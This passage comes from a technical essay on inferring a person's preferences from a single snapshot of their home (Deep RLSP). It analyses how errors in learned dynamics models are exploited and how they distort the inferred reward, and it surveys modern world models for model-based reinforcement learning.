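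Lindner and Shah ran into a similar problem when they tried to do without the simulator. They first used a recurrent state-space model, a world model that keeps a memory of earlier observations, to learn a latent state and its dynamics together. Deep RLSP found a reward and a policy that worked inside this model but not in the real environment. A forward model learned from the initial rollouts failed in the same way. Exploitation of model errors probably explains part of this failure, but the reward may also have been wrong, since Deep RLSP inferred it using the same flawed dynamics.

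A more accurate model would help, but it would have to be perfect to eliminate the problem. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, call a model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the real environment. In Alice's room, with the rewards used earlier, the detour is worth −6 and the straight path through the vase is worth −9. In a model where vases never break, the straight path is worth −4, so the model ranks it above the detour.

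The paper's main theorem shows that unless a model ranks every pair of policies exactly as the environment does, it reverses the order of at least one pair. A model that rates two policies as equal when one is really better must therefore also rank a worse policy above a better one in some other pair.

The proof is based on small changes to a policy's action probabilities. If a change raises the policy's value in reality but lowers it in the model, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If no policy has such a change, the two values always rise and fall together. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, and such functions are so constrained that the two rankings must then be identical.

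The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and discounted rewards. Neither the model nor the environment may give every policy the same value, and the agent must be free to make any small adjustment to at least one of its policies. These conditions are mild. They still hold if we consider only nearly optimal policies, so the reversals aren't limited to policies that nobody would use. However, a reversal could be tiny, and an optimizer might never come across it.

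The paper therefore also asks when a model can be trusted not to make large reversals. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and we are willing to tolerate reversals of up to m. Let d be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, for any state and action. The model is then safe if the effective horizon, which is 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ, is no longer than

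H = [ (1 + m) + √((1 − m)² + 4m/d) ] / 2.

With m = 1 and d = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon to only 101 steps.

The formula also shows why a good average score is not enough. In a deterministic maze, a model that assigns probability 1 to the wrong outcome of a transition has d = 1 for that transition. The safe horizon is then 2 steps (again with m = 1), even if every other transition is correct. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the model may do no harm over longer horizons, but an optimizer can exploit even a single missing wall.

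A flawed model can also cause a planner to fail even when the reward function is perfect. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) gives the example of a simple video game in which a spaceship fires at targets. A hit in the centre is worth 20 points and produces a particular pattern of explosion. The learned model predicted each pixel from a small area around it, so it couldn't draw the explosions correctly. Because the reward function depended on the correct patterns, it gave no points for hits in the simulated games. Planning then failed, even though the reward function gave the correct reward for every screen that the real game could produce.

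Talvitie solved this by running the model alongside the real game and training the reward function to give each of the model's distorted screens the score from the corresponding real screen. The agent then performed about as well as one planning with a perfect model. A robot inferring preferences can't use this repair because it has no real score to copy.

### Which repair fits which failure

Most repairs were designed for agents that already have a reward and need to predict the future. The last column of the table gives the main difficulty in using each repair to simulate Alice's past.

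| Failure | Repair | Difficulty when simulating the past |
|---|---|---|
| Errors compound | Short rollouts, or predictions that cover several steps at once | Much of the evidence may lie further back |
| The model handles its own imperfect predictions badly | Training on those predictions | The data record only one of the possible pasts |
| The policy exploits unfamiliar states | Ensembles, with penalties for uncertainty | Avoiding unfamiliar pasts biases the inference |
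| The data miss important states | More data where the model is wrong | The robot can't repeat what Alice did |
| Forward rollouts end in imaginary successes | Backward rollouts from good states | The errors fall in the part that serves as evidence |
| The model allows impossible transitions | Human judgements of realism | More than one realistic past may remain |

Short rollouts are the simplest repair, and Deep RLSP already depends on them. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) instead trains a model to predict the state several steps ahead from the current state and the planned actions, so the model never takes its own predictions as input. In the paper's bounds on the error in a policy's estimated value over T steps, one term grows with T − 1 for the multi-step model, compared with T(T − 1)/2 for a one-step model. At 30 steps, that is 29 instead of 435,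 although another term is the same for both. The multi-step model was also more accurate in a simulated moon landing. A backward version could jump from the snapshot to a state thirty steps earlier, but there are usually many more possible pasts at that distance than one step back, so the model would need to represent several of them well at once.

Another option is to train the model to recover from its own mistakes. In the spaceship game, Talvitie let the dynamics model run on its own predictions and trained it to get from each flawed screen to the correct next one. In a version where the targets' centres moved in a way the model could not represent, ordinary training failed catastrophically, while this method did much better. But the theory behind it assumes deterministic dynamics, and a state often has several possible pasts. Suppose the backward model guesses that the cup came from the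 left shelf, but in the recording it came from the right. The training would then teach the model that cups jump from one shelf to the other.

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained separately on the same task. Where they disagree, they probably have too little data. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes several ways to use this disagreement as a warning. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward where the models disagree, and MOReL stops a rollout when the uncertainty gets too high. COMBO instead lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, without measuring uncertainty. These precautions don't always work. When Wang and colleagues tested MOPO in a small maze, it scored −15 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

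Ensembles have a more basic weakness when used to infer preferences. Several networks trained on squared error could all predict that the cup was hanging between the shelves, so checking for disagreement would not reveal the error. Penalizing uncertainty could also mislead the robot. A cautious agent loses little by avoiding states it doesn't understand, but a robot that ignores every unfamiliar past will conclude that Alice did something familiar. It would systematically overlook the skilled and unusual work that is the best evidence of what she wants.

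Collecting more data is a better solution where possible. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite DAgger, an algorithm that collects corrections from an expert in the states where a learned model fails. DAgger needs an expert and access to the environment, both of which can be hard to obtain. In Alice's home, Alice would have to be the expert and show the robot what it was supposed to infer.

### Backward rollouts from good states

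Before Deep RLSP, researchers had already used backward models to help agents learn. *Recall Traces* (Goyal, Brakel and colleagues, 2018) starts from a state that the agent values highly and simulates ways the agent could have reached it. The agent then imitates these simulated routes, which is especially useful when rewards are rare. The backward model has the same two parts as Deep RLSP's. Goyal and colleagues trained it only on the agent's best trajectories, so it learned which pasts were likely from successful behaviour. They kept the routes fairly short because longer ones were more likely to drift away from anything the agent could do from its real starting point.

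Wang and colleagues used the same idea to prevent exploitation in agents that learn only from recorded data. They started each backward rollout from a recorded state and added the simulated transitions to the training data. To test whether the direction mattered, they switched to forward rollouts and kept the rest of the method the same. Backward rollouts did better in nine of twelve maze tasks. In the U-shaped maze with rewards only at the goal, backward rollouts scored 140. Forward rollouts scored 8, which was worse than the 41 that the same learning algorithm scored with no simulated data.

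Backward rollouts have this advantage because their errors affect where a rollout starts rather than where it ends. A forward rollout may lead from a real state to an imaginary one, so an agent can learn to pursue a success that doesn't exist. When a backward rollout is wrong, it may start in an impossible state, but it still ends in a real one. The agent will never be in that impossible state, so learning the wrong action there does little harm.

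Preference inference can't benefit from this in the same way. The program starts from the real end of the rollout, the snapshot, and infers what Alice did from the simulated part, so it treats an impossible past as evidence just as it would a real one. The success of backward rollouts in reinforcement learning is therefore weaker support for Deep RLSP than it looks.

### Correcting the dynamics with human judgement

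A newer approach is to ask people which of two simulated events looks more realistic. Most people can't write down the equations of motion for a falling cup, but they can easily tell that it shouldn't pass through the table. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use such comparisons to train the dynamics model itself. The probability that a person will judge sequence i more realistic than sequence j is

P(i is more realistic than j) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ_j − ℓ_i)),

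where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all the transitions in the sequence. Training adjusts the model until the sequences that people find realistic are also the ones it considers likely. This is the same formula that Bayesian REX used to learn rewards from comparisons, with ℓ in place of the total reward.

The question people are asked has to be about realism. In one of the paper's examples, two simulated agents head for the same goal, and one gets there in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall. Someone asked which agent did better might choose the faster one and thereby reward the exploit, but would reject it if asked which was more realistic.

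Most randomly chosen comparisons are wasted on transitions that the model already predicts well. RENEW, the paper's algorithm, therefore uses an ensemble of models and collects comparisons for the states where they disagree most. The main test used mazes and models already trained on 500 recorded transitions each. On 10×10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of transitions predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, while the same number for randomly chosen states raised it to 93.2%. On 20×20 mazes the advantage was smaller, at 94.9% against 93.2%.

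If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, a ten-step path would be entirely correct 27% of the time before the repair and 75% after it. For a thirty-step path, the figures would be 2% and 43%. The improvement is large, but many long simulations would still contain an impossible step. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's errors and uncertainty but did not test whether policies trained in it stopped exploiting it. The theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* implies that the repaired model is still exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly.

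Comparisons are also a very inefficient way to learn dynamics from scratch. Without earlier training, the model needed about a million answers to match ordinary supervised learning with a thousand transitions. Each answer indicates only which of two events is more realistic, whereas a recorded transition shows exactly what happened. The method is therefore much better suited to repairing a model than to building one. Choosing the right states to ask about also reduced forgetting. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 100,000 answers about random states raised the trained model's error from 0.038 to 0.043, while RENEW reduced it to 0.026.

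These answers all came from a program rather than from people. The program knew the true dynamics and chose whichever prediction was closer to the truth, so its answers were free of human mistakes and fatigue. Each question covered just one transition. In two simple tasks with continuous movement, choosing questions by disagreement was less reliable and in some settings did worse than choosing them at random. This is partly because two predictions of a smooth movement are often nearly identical, and people would probably have even more trouble telling them apart than the program did.

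This kind of feedback could also help robots infer the past. Anyone would reject a cup hanging in the air between two shelves, and cups fall the same way in every home, so people would not have to answer the same questions again for each robot. But a cup on either shelf is realistic, so people could use their sense of physics to rule out impossible pasts, but not to judge which of the possible ones is likely for Alice.

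A good forward model could help with both problems. The program could use a backward model only to propose pasts, and weight each one by how likely it is under the forward dynamics and the current guess at Alice's policy, much as the backward sampler for gridworlds does. A past with a floating cup would get almost no weight, because cups don't move from mid-air to the table that way. The choice between the shelves would no longer depend on the habits of whoever produced the training data, although the program would still need some idea of where the cups started. Continuous states make this harder. A slightly wrong proposal would almost never lead exactly to the next state, so the program would have to allow some tolerance. It would also have to propose the true past reasonably often, because weighting can't recover a past that the backward model never suggests. Deep RLSP had an accurate forward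 model in its simulator, but a robot in Alice's home would have to learn one.

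## How far does an error in the dynamics distort the inferred preference?

Suppose the robot has perfect features but underestimates how easily vases break. In the three-trip example, walking through the vase always broke it, so an intact vase made the robot 87% sure that Alice cares. If a learned model instead gives breakage a probability of only 10%, and the probabilities of her routes stay the same, the vase survives each trip with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.995 if she cares, 0.95 if she is indifferent and 0.905 if she wants it broken. The table gives the robot's conclusions after three trips for several versions of the model.

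| Chance that a collision breaks the vase, according to the model | She cares | She is indifferent | She wants it broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (correct) | 87% | 13% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 84% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 62% | 28% | 10% |
| 10% | 38% | 33% | 29% |

The robot began by giving each hypothesis a probability of one third, so with the worst model it has learned almost nothing. With that model, Alice would have to make 44 trips before the robot was as confident as it should have been after three. But a small error has little effect here, and "she cares" remains the most probable hypothesis throughout.

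When the vase is broken, the same error raises the inferred probability that Alice wanted it broken from 50% to 62%, because if collisions rarely break vases, a broken one suggests that she kept walking into it.

RLSP would do even worse, because it uses the dynamics to work out both what Alice's actions led to and which actions she would choose. Suppose the three hypotheses give a broken vase weights of −3, 0 and +3, and the two routes are equally long. In a model where collisions break the vase 10% of the time, walking through the vase lowers a caring Alice's reward by only 0.3 on average, so RLSP predicts that she will do so on 43% of trips instead of 5%. Her predicted behaviour is now nearly the same under all three hypotheses, and after the vase is seen intact, their probabilities are 34%, 33% and 33%.

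### A gamble that leaves no trace

Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that any error in the transition function, however small, can leave the inferred reward far from the true one. This holds for the standard models of behaviour, including the one in RLSP. The vase example suggests that a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong answer, but that is not true in general.

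The proof depends on these models responding only to the expected reward of an action. Suppose an action leads to one of two outcomes, worth +10 and −10. At even odds its expected payoff is zero, so neither the payoffs nor swapping them affects behaviour. A robot whose model has even odds can therefore add these payoffs to its inferred reward, or subtract them, and explain Alice's behaviour equally well. But if the real odds are 60 to 40 in favour of the +10 outcome, adding them raises the action's expected reward by 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, while subtracting them lowers it by 2.

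A more accurate model doesn't solve this, because the payoffs can be larger. If the real odds are 50.1 to 49.9, payoffs of ±1,000 again have an expected value of +2.

Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They first remove differences that can't affect how the rewards rank policies, then rescale both rewards to the same size and compare them. A distance of 0 means the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards have a distance close to 0.5, so an inferred reward that far from the true one is about as good as one picked at random.

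By the theorem, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed if there is any error in the dynamics. The 0.5 comes from comparing a reward that consists only of the gamble with its negative. Where the odds are uneven, these two rewards are opposites, at a distance of 1. If the observed behaviour fits both, any single reward the robot infers must be at least 0.5 away from one of them.

Skalse and Abate also give a less artificial example, a grid whose edges wrap around. In the slippery version, an agent that tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. Suppose one reward function gives +1 for any of the three rightward moves, and a second gives −1 for moving straight right and +2 for each diagonal. Both reverse the signs for leftward moves. On the slippery grid, both give an average of +1 for trying to go right. If the agent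 always moves as intended, however, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left.

The theorem assumes that the robot knows the probability of every action in every state, which is far more information than a snapshot contains. Unlike an error in the dynamics, a wrong value of β, which measures how rational Alice is, does no harm in this analysis because it only rescales the inferred reward.

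### Does a weighted sum of state features escape?

The theorem gives the worst case over all rewards that depend on a state, an action and the next state. In a room with a thousand states and five actions, such a reward has five million numbers, and behaviour can constrain at most 5,000 combinations of them, one for each state and action. Behaviour leaves the rest undetermined, so the reward can contain gambles that behaviour does not reveal. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the class of rewards may avoid some of the problem, provided the class still contains the true reward.

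Requiring the reward to be linear in state features restricts it severely. The reward might have a dozen weights, and it has to value a broken vase equally however it broke. With the vase as the only feature, this restriction lets the robot infer the right sign for the weight even when its dynamics model underestimates the chance of breakage, as long as that chance is above zero. Suppose the robot has watched Alice choose between the two routes and knows that she walks through the vase 5% of the time. From her choices, it can infer the product of the weight and the chance of breakage, which is about −3. If its model puts that chance at 90% instead of 100%, it infers a weight of −3.3. At 10%, it infers −30, which is badly exaggerated.

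The exaggerated weight may do no harm at first. A robot that plans with the same wrong model multiplies −30 by 10% and gets back to −3, so it makes the same detours as Alice. But if it uses the weight in another situation, where its model correctly predicts that a dropped vase always breaks, it will go to ten times too much effort to prevent a fall. When the robot sees only the snapshot, the errors don't cancel this way, because it has to infer Alice's route as well as her reason for taking it.

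Linearity doesn't help, however, when an action has only a slight effect on a feature. Suppose the feature is +1 for a healthy plant and −1 for a dead one, and a plant survives 50% of the time if left alone and 51% of the time if watered. Alice loves her plants and gives this feature a weight of 100, so watering is worth 2 to her and she waters them 88% of the time. The robot's model wrongly predicts that watering lowers the chance of survival to 49%. Because Alice keeps doing something the robot believes is slightly harmful, the weight that best explains her behavior is −100. An error of two percentage points in the model has reversed the inferred preference, putting it at the maximum distance of 1 from the true one.

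A prior that favours small weights would make the robot less confident that Alice hates plants, but it would not correct the sign of the inferred weight. A linear reward therefore protects the inference only where actions change the features by much more than the model's error, as walking into a vase does. Many household actions have smaller or slower effects, and for those the model mainly needs to predict the direction of the effect correctly.

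### Milder bounds and their conditions

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They first showed that, when actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the robot assumes but whose reward is very different from the inferred one. This person deviates from the assumed model only in tiny regions around the actions in the data. But Hong and colleagues think such a coincidence is unlikely in practice.

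Their main result limits the average error in the weights:

average of ‖inferred θ − true θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D measures how much the person's choices differ from the assumed ones, averaged over the states the person visits. If the difference comes from the dynamics, D is at most proportional to the largest error in the transition probabilities. So as the model improves, the limit on the reward error falls steadily to zero.

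The result requires two assumptions that Skalse and Abate's theorem does not. Exactly one set of weights must fit the data best, which rules out the gamble. The probabilities of actions must also be *strongly log-concave* in the weights, which means that the logarithm of each probability, plotted against the weights, curves downward by at least c everywhere. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a weight rises must not become attractive again as the weight rises further. Hong and colleagues found a simple violation in a three-by-three grid, where going up is the best move when the weight is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

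The constant c also explains why the bound doesn't contradict the plant example. For a choice between two actions whose effects on a feature differ by e, the curvature is e² × p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them, so it can't exceed e²/4. The difference e is 1 for the vase but 0.02 for the plant, so for the plant c is at most 0.0001 and the factor 2/c is at least 20,000. The bound still holds, but it allows very large errors. Even in easier cases, it is better evidence that the error in the inferred preference shrinks with the error in the dynamics than of how large either error is. In Hong and colleagues' gridworlds, with five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the limit on D is 75,000 times the error in the transition probabilities.

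The errors they measured were much smaller. In three gridworlds, a simulated person underestimated the agent's 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. The error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than the difference in behaviour. The researchers then collected demonstrations from ten people steering a simulated lunar lander and trained a policy to imitate them. As they moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards this policy, the inferred position of the landing pad became steadily more accurate. Both tests, however, had only one unknown number to infer, whereas a home has many preferences that could be confused with one another.

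*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), a longer treatment of the theory, cites another experimental study, by Chan and colleagues (2021), which found that wrong models of behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the models improve. The experiments thus fit the milder bounds better than the worst case, but they can't rule out the worst case because nobody designed the tasks to contain hidden gambles.

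### Varying the model's capacity on the cheetah

A more direct test is to vary the accuracy of the dynamics model deliberately. In *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this by changing the width of the model's hidden layers from 8 to 256 units, using a half-cheetah environment with added random noise. Their method learns a reward from expert demonstrations, and part of that reward depends on the dynamics model's predictions of what happens next. They trained the policy only on real transitions, not ones generated by the model, so that errors in the model could affect the policy only through the reward.

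Wider networks predicted the dynamics more accurately, and the resulting policies performed better. The improvement was clear from 8 to 16 units and from 16 to 32, then shrank as the model error levelled out. These results are averages over three training runs, each with ten expert demonstrations.

This is encouraging and suggests that a moderately accurate model can be enough, and that an ordinary learning algorithm doesn't automatically find the worst reward that fits. But the experiment measured how well the cheetah ran, and a reward can be wrong in many ways that don't affect running. The robot also had whole demonstrations and used its model to look one step ahead. Working from a snapshot requires simulating many steps backwards, where errors grow much faster.

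In a separate test without noise, Zhan and colleagues' full method scored 6,510 on the cheetah, compared with 10,102 for a method with no dynamics model and 13,499 for the expert. They suspect compounding model errors caused the lower score. The policy also trained on imaginary transitions in that test, so the lower score may not have come from a distorted reward.

Zhan and colleagues also proved a bound, which appears to contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem. For every reward that explains the expert under the true dynamics, there is a reward that explains the expert under the learned model and differs from it by at most

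γ/(1 − γ) × (number of states) × (model error) × (largest reward).

The theorems are compatible because several rewards can fit. This one shows that at least one of them is close to the truth, and Skalse and Abate's shows that another may be far from it. A robot can't tell them apart from the fit alone, so which one it infers depends on its prior and its features. The bound is also very loose. With a thousand states and γ = 0.99, a model error of 0.01% allows the reward to be wrong by almost ten times the largest reward.

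### What Alice thought would happen

A robot with a perfect model of the room can still infer the wrong preference, because people act on their own expectations. Suppose Alice would hate to break the vase but thinks it is unbreakable. She has no reason to walk around it, so she takes each route half the time, and after three trips there is an 87.5% chance that the vase is broken. The robot infers her preference as though she knew the vase could break, so it assigns a probability of only 7% to her caring about it.

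If the robot knew that Alice thinks the vase is unbreakable, it would draw no conclusion about her preference. She would walk the same way whether she wanted the vase whole or broken, so each hypothesis should stay at one third. A better world model won't correct the robot's mistake, because the error is in what the robot assumes Alice believes. Skalse and Abate's theorem also covers this case, since it concerns any mismatch between the dynamics a person acts on and the dynamics the robot uses to interpret those actions.

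Such mismatches are common. Hong and colleagues cite studies in which people underestimated the effect of inertia on thrown objects and overestimated their control over chance events. In their lunar lander game, people generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. A robot that assumed they understood the physics might conclude that they were aiming for the crash site.

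The remedy is to use two transition models. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, write the probability of a demonstration as

P(start) × Π π(action | state; reward, believed dynamics) × P(next state | state, action; real dynamics).

The person chooses actions using their beliefs about the dynamics, but the real dynamics determine the results. RLSP uses the same formula with one set of dynamics for both the choice and the result. Herman and colleagues instead estimate the reward, the beliefs and the real dynamics together, by finding the combination that makes the demonstrations most likely.

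One advantage of joint estimation is that it can use actions to learn about unobserved transitions. If Alice always walks around the vase, the data contain no collisions, but her detours suggest that she expects a collision to end badly. Learning the dynamics separately would miss this. Herman and colleagues tested joint estimation on a small artificial problem and on a task where the learned reward had to work in a new setting. Joint estimation needed fewer demonstrations and estimated both rewards and transitions more accurately.

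However, joint estimation can't always separate a belief from a preference. From Alice's detours, the robot can infer only the product of how likely she thinks the vase is to break and how much she would mind. She may be certain that it would break and have a weight of −3, or think the chance is 10% and have a weight of −30. Watching real vases break would teach the robot the true probability, but not Alice's estimate of it. Skalse and Abate cite a more general result by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed in 2018 that a learner can't recover both a reward and a model of behaviour from one set of data just by preferring the simplest combined explanation.

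More varied evidence would help. If somebody is about to drop the vase on a stone floor, Alice surely expects it to break, so her effort to catch it reveals the weight alone. A single snapshot is unlikely to contain evidence of such a moment. The robot could also assume that people's beliefs about ordinary objects are mostly right, which is reasonable for vases but much less so for software or medicines.

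### Living with an uncertain model

Another approach is to accept that the dynamics are uncertain and infer preferences in a way that doesn't depend too much on them. For example, Viano and colleagues (2021), whose work Skalse and Abate recommend, designed an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm to be more robust when the learner's dynamics differ from the demonstrator's.

A simple precaution, given the results in the vase table, is to average over several models instead of trusting one. Suppose the robot gives equal probability to a model in which collisions always break vases and one in which they do so 10% of the time. If it averages the likelihoods before applying Bayes' rule, it becomes 52% sure that Alice cares. Its confidence falls between that of a robot with the right model and the lower confidence of one that is sure of the wrong model. An ensemble of dynamics models could supply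 the alternatives if its members don't all make the same mistake.

Averaging works well for the vase because collisions make breakage more likely in every model. For the plant, watering would help in one model and harm in another, so the average effect might be close to zero. The robot should then conclude very little from the watering, which is much better than concluding that Alice wants her plants dead, and it could also ask her what she wants.

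### Asking about outcomes

How the robot asks about preferences matters, because a person's answers can also depend on mistaken beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) considers a person who compares short clips of a robot's behaviour. In one example, the robot is in a corridor with treasure to its right, but the person prefers the clip in which it goes left, because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around and that leaving on the left is a short cut to the treasure. A learner that assumes the person understands the grid may infer that something valuable is at the left-hand edge.

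Marklund and Van Roy's solution is to give each clip a score with two parts:

score = total reward during the clip + V(final state),

where V is the person's own estimate of how well things will go afterwards. The probability of preferring one clip rises with the difference between the scores, in the usual Boltzmann-rational way. The program learns the reward and V together. The mistaken belief in a short cut then shows up as a high V at the left-hand edge, and the reward still comes from the treasure alone.

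They tested this on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who had the same goal, but only one believed the grid wrapped around. The program recovered the same reward from both, although it needed about 15,000 comparisons to bring the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips ended in the same state, because V then cancels out and the person's expectations no longer affect the choice.

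This works because a clip shows what happened as well as what somebody did. If Alice watches a clip of a person walking into a vase and breaking it, it no longer matters that she thought vases were unbreakable. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that separating goals from beliefs may take stronger assumptions when a learner sees only actions. A snapshot contains an outcome, but Alice may not have expected it when she acted or noticed it since. If the robot knew to ask, it could find out which outcome she prefers with a single question, by showing her a picture of the broken vase next to one of the same room with the vase intact.

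## What do the world models of model-based reinforcement learning offer?

Deep RLSP used a VAE for the features, a simulator for the forward dynamics and a separate network for the backward dynamics. A modern world model learns its forward dynamics from recordings, usually of camera images, and often learns the features at the same time. The four main families differ mostly in what they are trained to predict: the next image, the next latent state, the output of a separately trained vision network, or the frames of a large video collection.

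### Recurrent state-space models

The agents of the Dreamer series, up to DreamerV3, use a *recurrent state-space model*. Its latent state has two parts: a memory h, which the network updates at each step from the previous latent state and action, and a random part z. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the loss at each time step as

−ln p(image | h, z) − ln p(reward | h, z) + KL(q(z | h, image) ‖ p(z | h)).

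The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing the image, and the second penalizes errors in predicting the reward. In the third, q is the network's estimate of z from the image and p is its prediction of z from memory alone. The third term compares q with p, whereas a VAE compares q with a fixed bell curve. This pushes the encoder towards features that the dynamics can predict. During a simulation there is no image, so the program samples z from p. Different samples lead to different futures, so the model can represent that a falling vase may or may not break.

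The memory keeps track of things that are out of sight. It can also make it worthwhile to encode small objects, such as the nine-pixel vase that the VAE dropped. In that example, encoding half a unit of information about the vase added a penalty of 0.5 and reduced the reconstruction error by only 0.18, and a VAE incurs the penalty again for every image. A recurrent model could encode the vase once, keep it in memory and use it to reduce the error at every later step. In this idealized case, the vase would be worth encoding in any sequence of three or more images.

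Memory is less useful to a robot that has only a snapshot, because its memory is empty when it arrives. The robot could fill some of it by looking around before touching anything, but it would learn only about the present.

*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) tested DreamerV3 without letting the task's reward influence the world model. The agent explored and received a bonus for things such as novelty or prediction errors, while separate networks learned the task inside the model. On 25 simulated control tasks, with measurements of the body as input and a million steps of exploration, many versions matched an agent trained on the reward. On Craftax, a game about gathering materials and making tools, with images as input, the best version reached only 51% of the reward-trained agent's score after five million steps.

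### Predicting only the latent state

TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang published in 2024, has no decoder. Its loss adds up three prediction errors:

loss = error in the next latent state + error in the reward + error in the value.

The value is the total future reward. If the encoder gave every image the same latent state, the network couldn't predict rewards or values, so the reward and value terms prevent this collapse.

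Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, prevent it without using a reward:

loss = ‖predicted next latent state − encoded next latent state‖² + λ × SIGReg.

SIGReg projects a batch of latent states onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the distribution of values along each direction is from a standard bell curve. An encoder that returned the same numbers for every image would receive a large penalty, because all the values along each direction would be identical. The small model has 15 million parameters and learns from recorded images and actions in a few hours on one graphics processor. To plan, the program encodes a picture of the goal, simulates many action sequences, and looks for one whose final latent state is close to the goal's.

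The latest results come from Σ-LeWM, the variant with the extra backward and inverse tasks. Zu and colleagues planned five latent steps ahead, which covers 25 environment steps. Compared with the original, Σ-LeWM raised the success rate from 90% to 94.5% on pushing a T-shaped block into place, and from 11% to 75% on assembling gears.

Zu and colleagues also measured what a weighted sum of the latent numbers can recover, which matters here because Deep RLSP's reward is a weighted sum. In a task where a robot arm moves a cube, a weighted sum of the original model's latent numbers explained 84% of the variation in the position of the robot's hand and 93% in the cube's horizontal position. Training the model to predict several steps ahead raised the figure for the hand to 98% but reduced the figure for the cube to 65%. Adding the backward and inverse tasks raised the cube's figure to 85%. A robot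 inferring Alice's preferences would be better off with the original model, since those preferences are about her belongings and not the robot's hand.

### Frozen pretrained features

DINO-WM uses the features of DINOv2, the pretrained vision network, and trains only the dynamics:

loss = ‖predicted next features − DINOv2 features of the next image‖².

The encoder, which learned from about 124 million images, stays fixed, so it can't collapse.

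The comparison by Maes and colleagues suggests that a weighted sum also works well with DINOv2's features. In the block-pushing task, a weighted sum of these features gave estimates of the block's angle that had a correlation of 0.98 with the true angle, compared with 0.90 for LeWorldModel's features. A small neural network could recover the angle almost perfectly from either set of features. DINO-WM also planned slightly better in the cube task, which is three-dimensional and visually more complex, while LeWorldModel did better at pushing the block and at moving a two-jointed arm.

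DINO-WM describes each image with about 200 times as many tokens (lists of numbers, here one for each patch of the image), and planning with it takes up to 48 times as long. If every number in every patch had its own reward weight, the robot could value an unbroken vase on the left of the picture but not on the right. Using the same weights for all patches and adding up the results would avoid this and leave far fewer weights to infer.

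### Video models conditioned on actions

Large video models learn from broader recordings. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), Genie consists of a tokenizer that compresses video, a dynamics model that predicts the compressed frames one after another, and a learned set of latent actions. A latent action stands for whatever the player did between two frames, so nobody has to record the key presses.

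Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe, belongs to this family despite its name. Its tokenizer learns by reconstructing images with some patches hidden. The dynamics model then receives a sequence of compressed frames with noise added, together with the actions, and has to recover the clean frames:

loss = w × ‖predicted clean frame − true clean frame‖²,

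where w gives more weight to frames with less noise. A further term trains the model to remove a lot of noise at once. To generate a frame, the program starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes, so different noise can produce different futures.

When a world model generates video frame by frame, errors in one frame can cause errors in the next. An earlier training method has the network predict the direction from noise to frame, which produces small errors that accumulate in long videos. Dreamer 4 instead predicts the frame itself. During generation, it also adds a little noise to the earlier frames, so that their errors affect the next frame less.

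Hafner and colleagues trained the model on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, then had a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall and riding a boat, compared with 5 in Oasis, an earlier model. They also trained a policy inside the model without access to the game. In the real game, the policy made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and found diamonds in 0.7%, making it the first agent to find diamonds by learning only from recordings.

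The model needed few recorded actions. With actions for 100 of the 2,541 hours, it gained 85% of the accuracy that the full set of actions provides, on a pixel-by-pixel measure. It also gained 76% in two regions of the game for which it had video but no actions.

This could help a lot with learning the dynamics of a home, because there are many videos of people making tea but hardly any with the actions recorded. But Hafner and colleagues have tested learning from unlabelled video only in Minecraft. They also trained the model on recordings of a robot arm. People could steer the simulated arm to pick up objects and turn over a bowl, but Hafner and colleagues judged its physics by eye.

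### Which of the five ingredients they supply

| Ingredient | Recurrent state-space models | Latent prediction | Frozen features | Video models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature function | Yes, trained with the dynamics | Yes, trained with the dynamics | Yes, trained on other images | Yes, from the tokenizer |
| Forward dynamics model | Yes, with memory and several possible outcomes | Yes, usually with one outcome | Yes, usually with one outcome | Yes, with several possible outcomes |
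| Backward dynamics model | No | No, though Σ-LeWM trains one and discards it | No | No |
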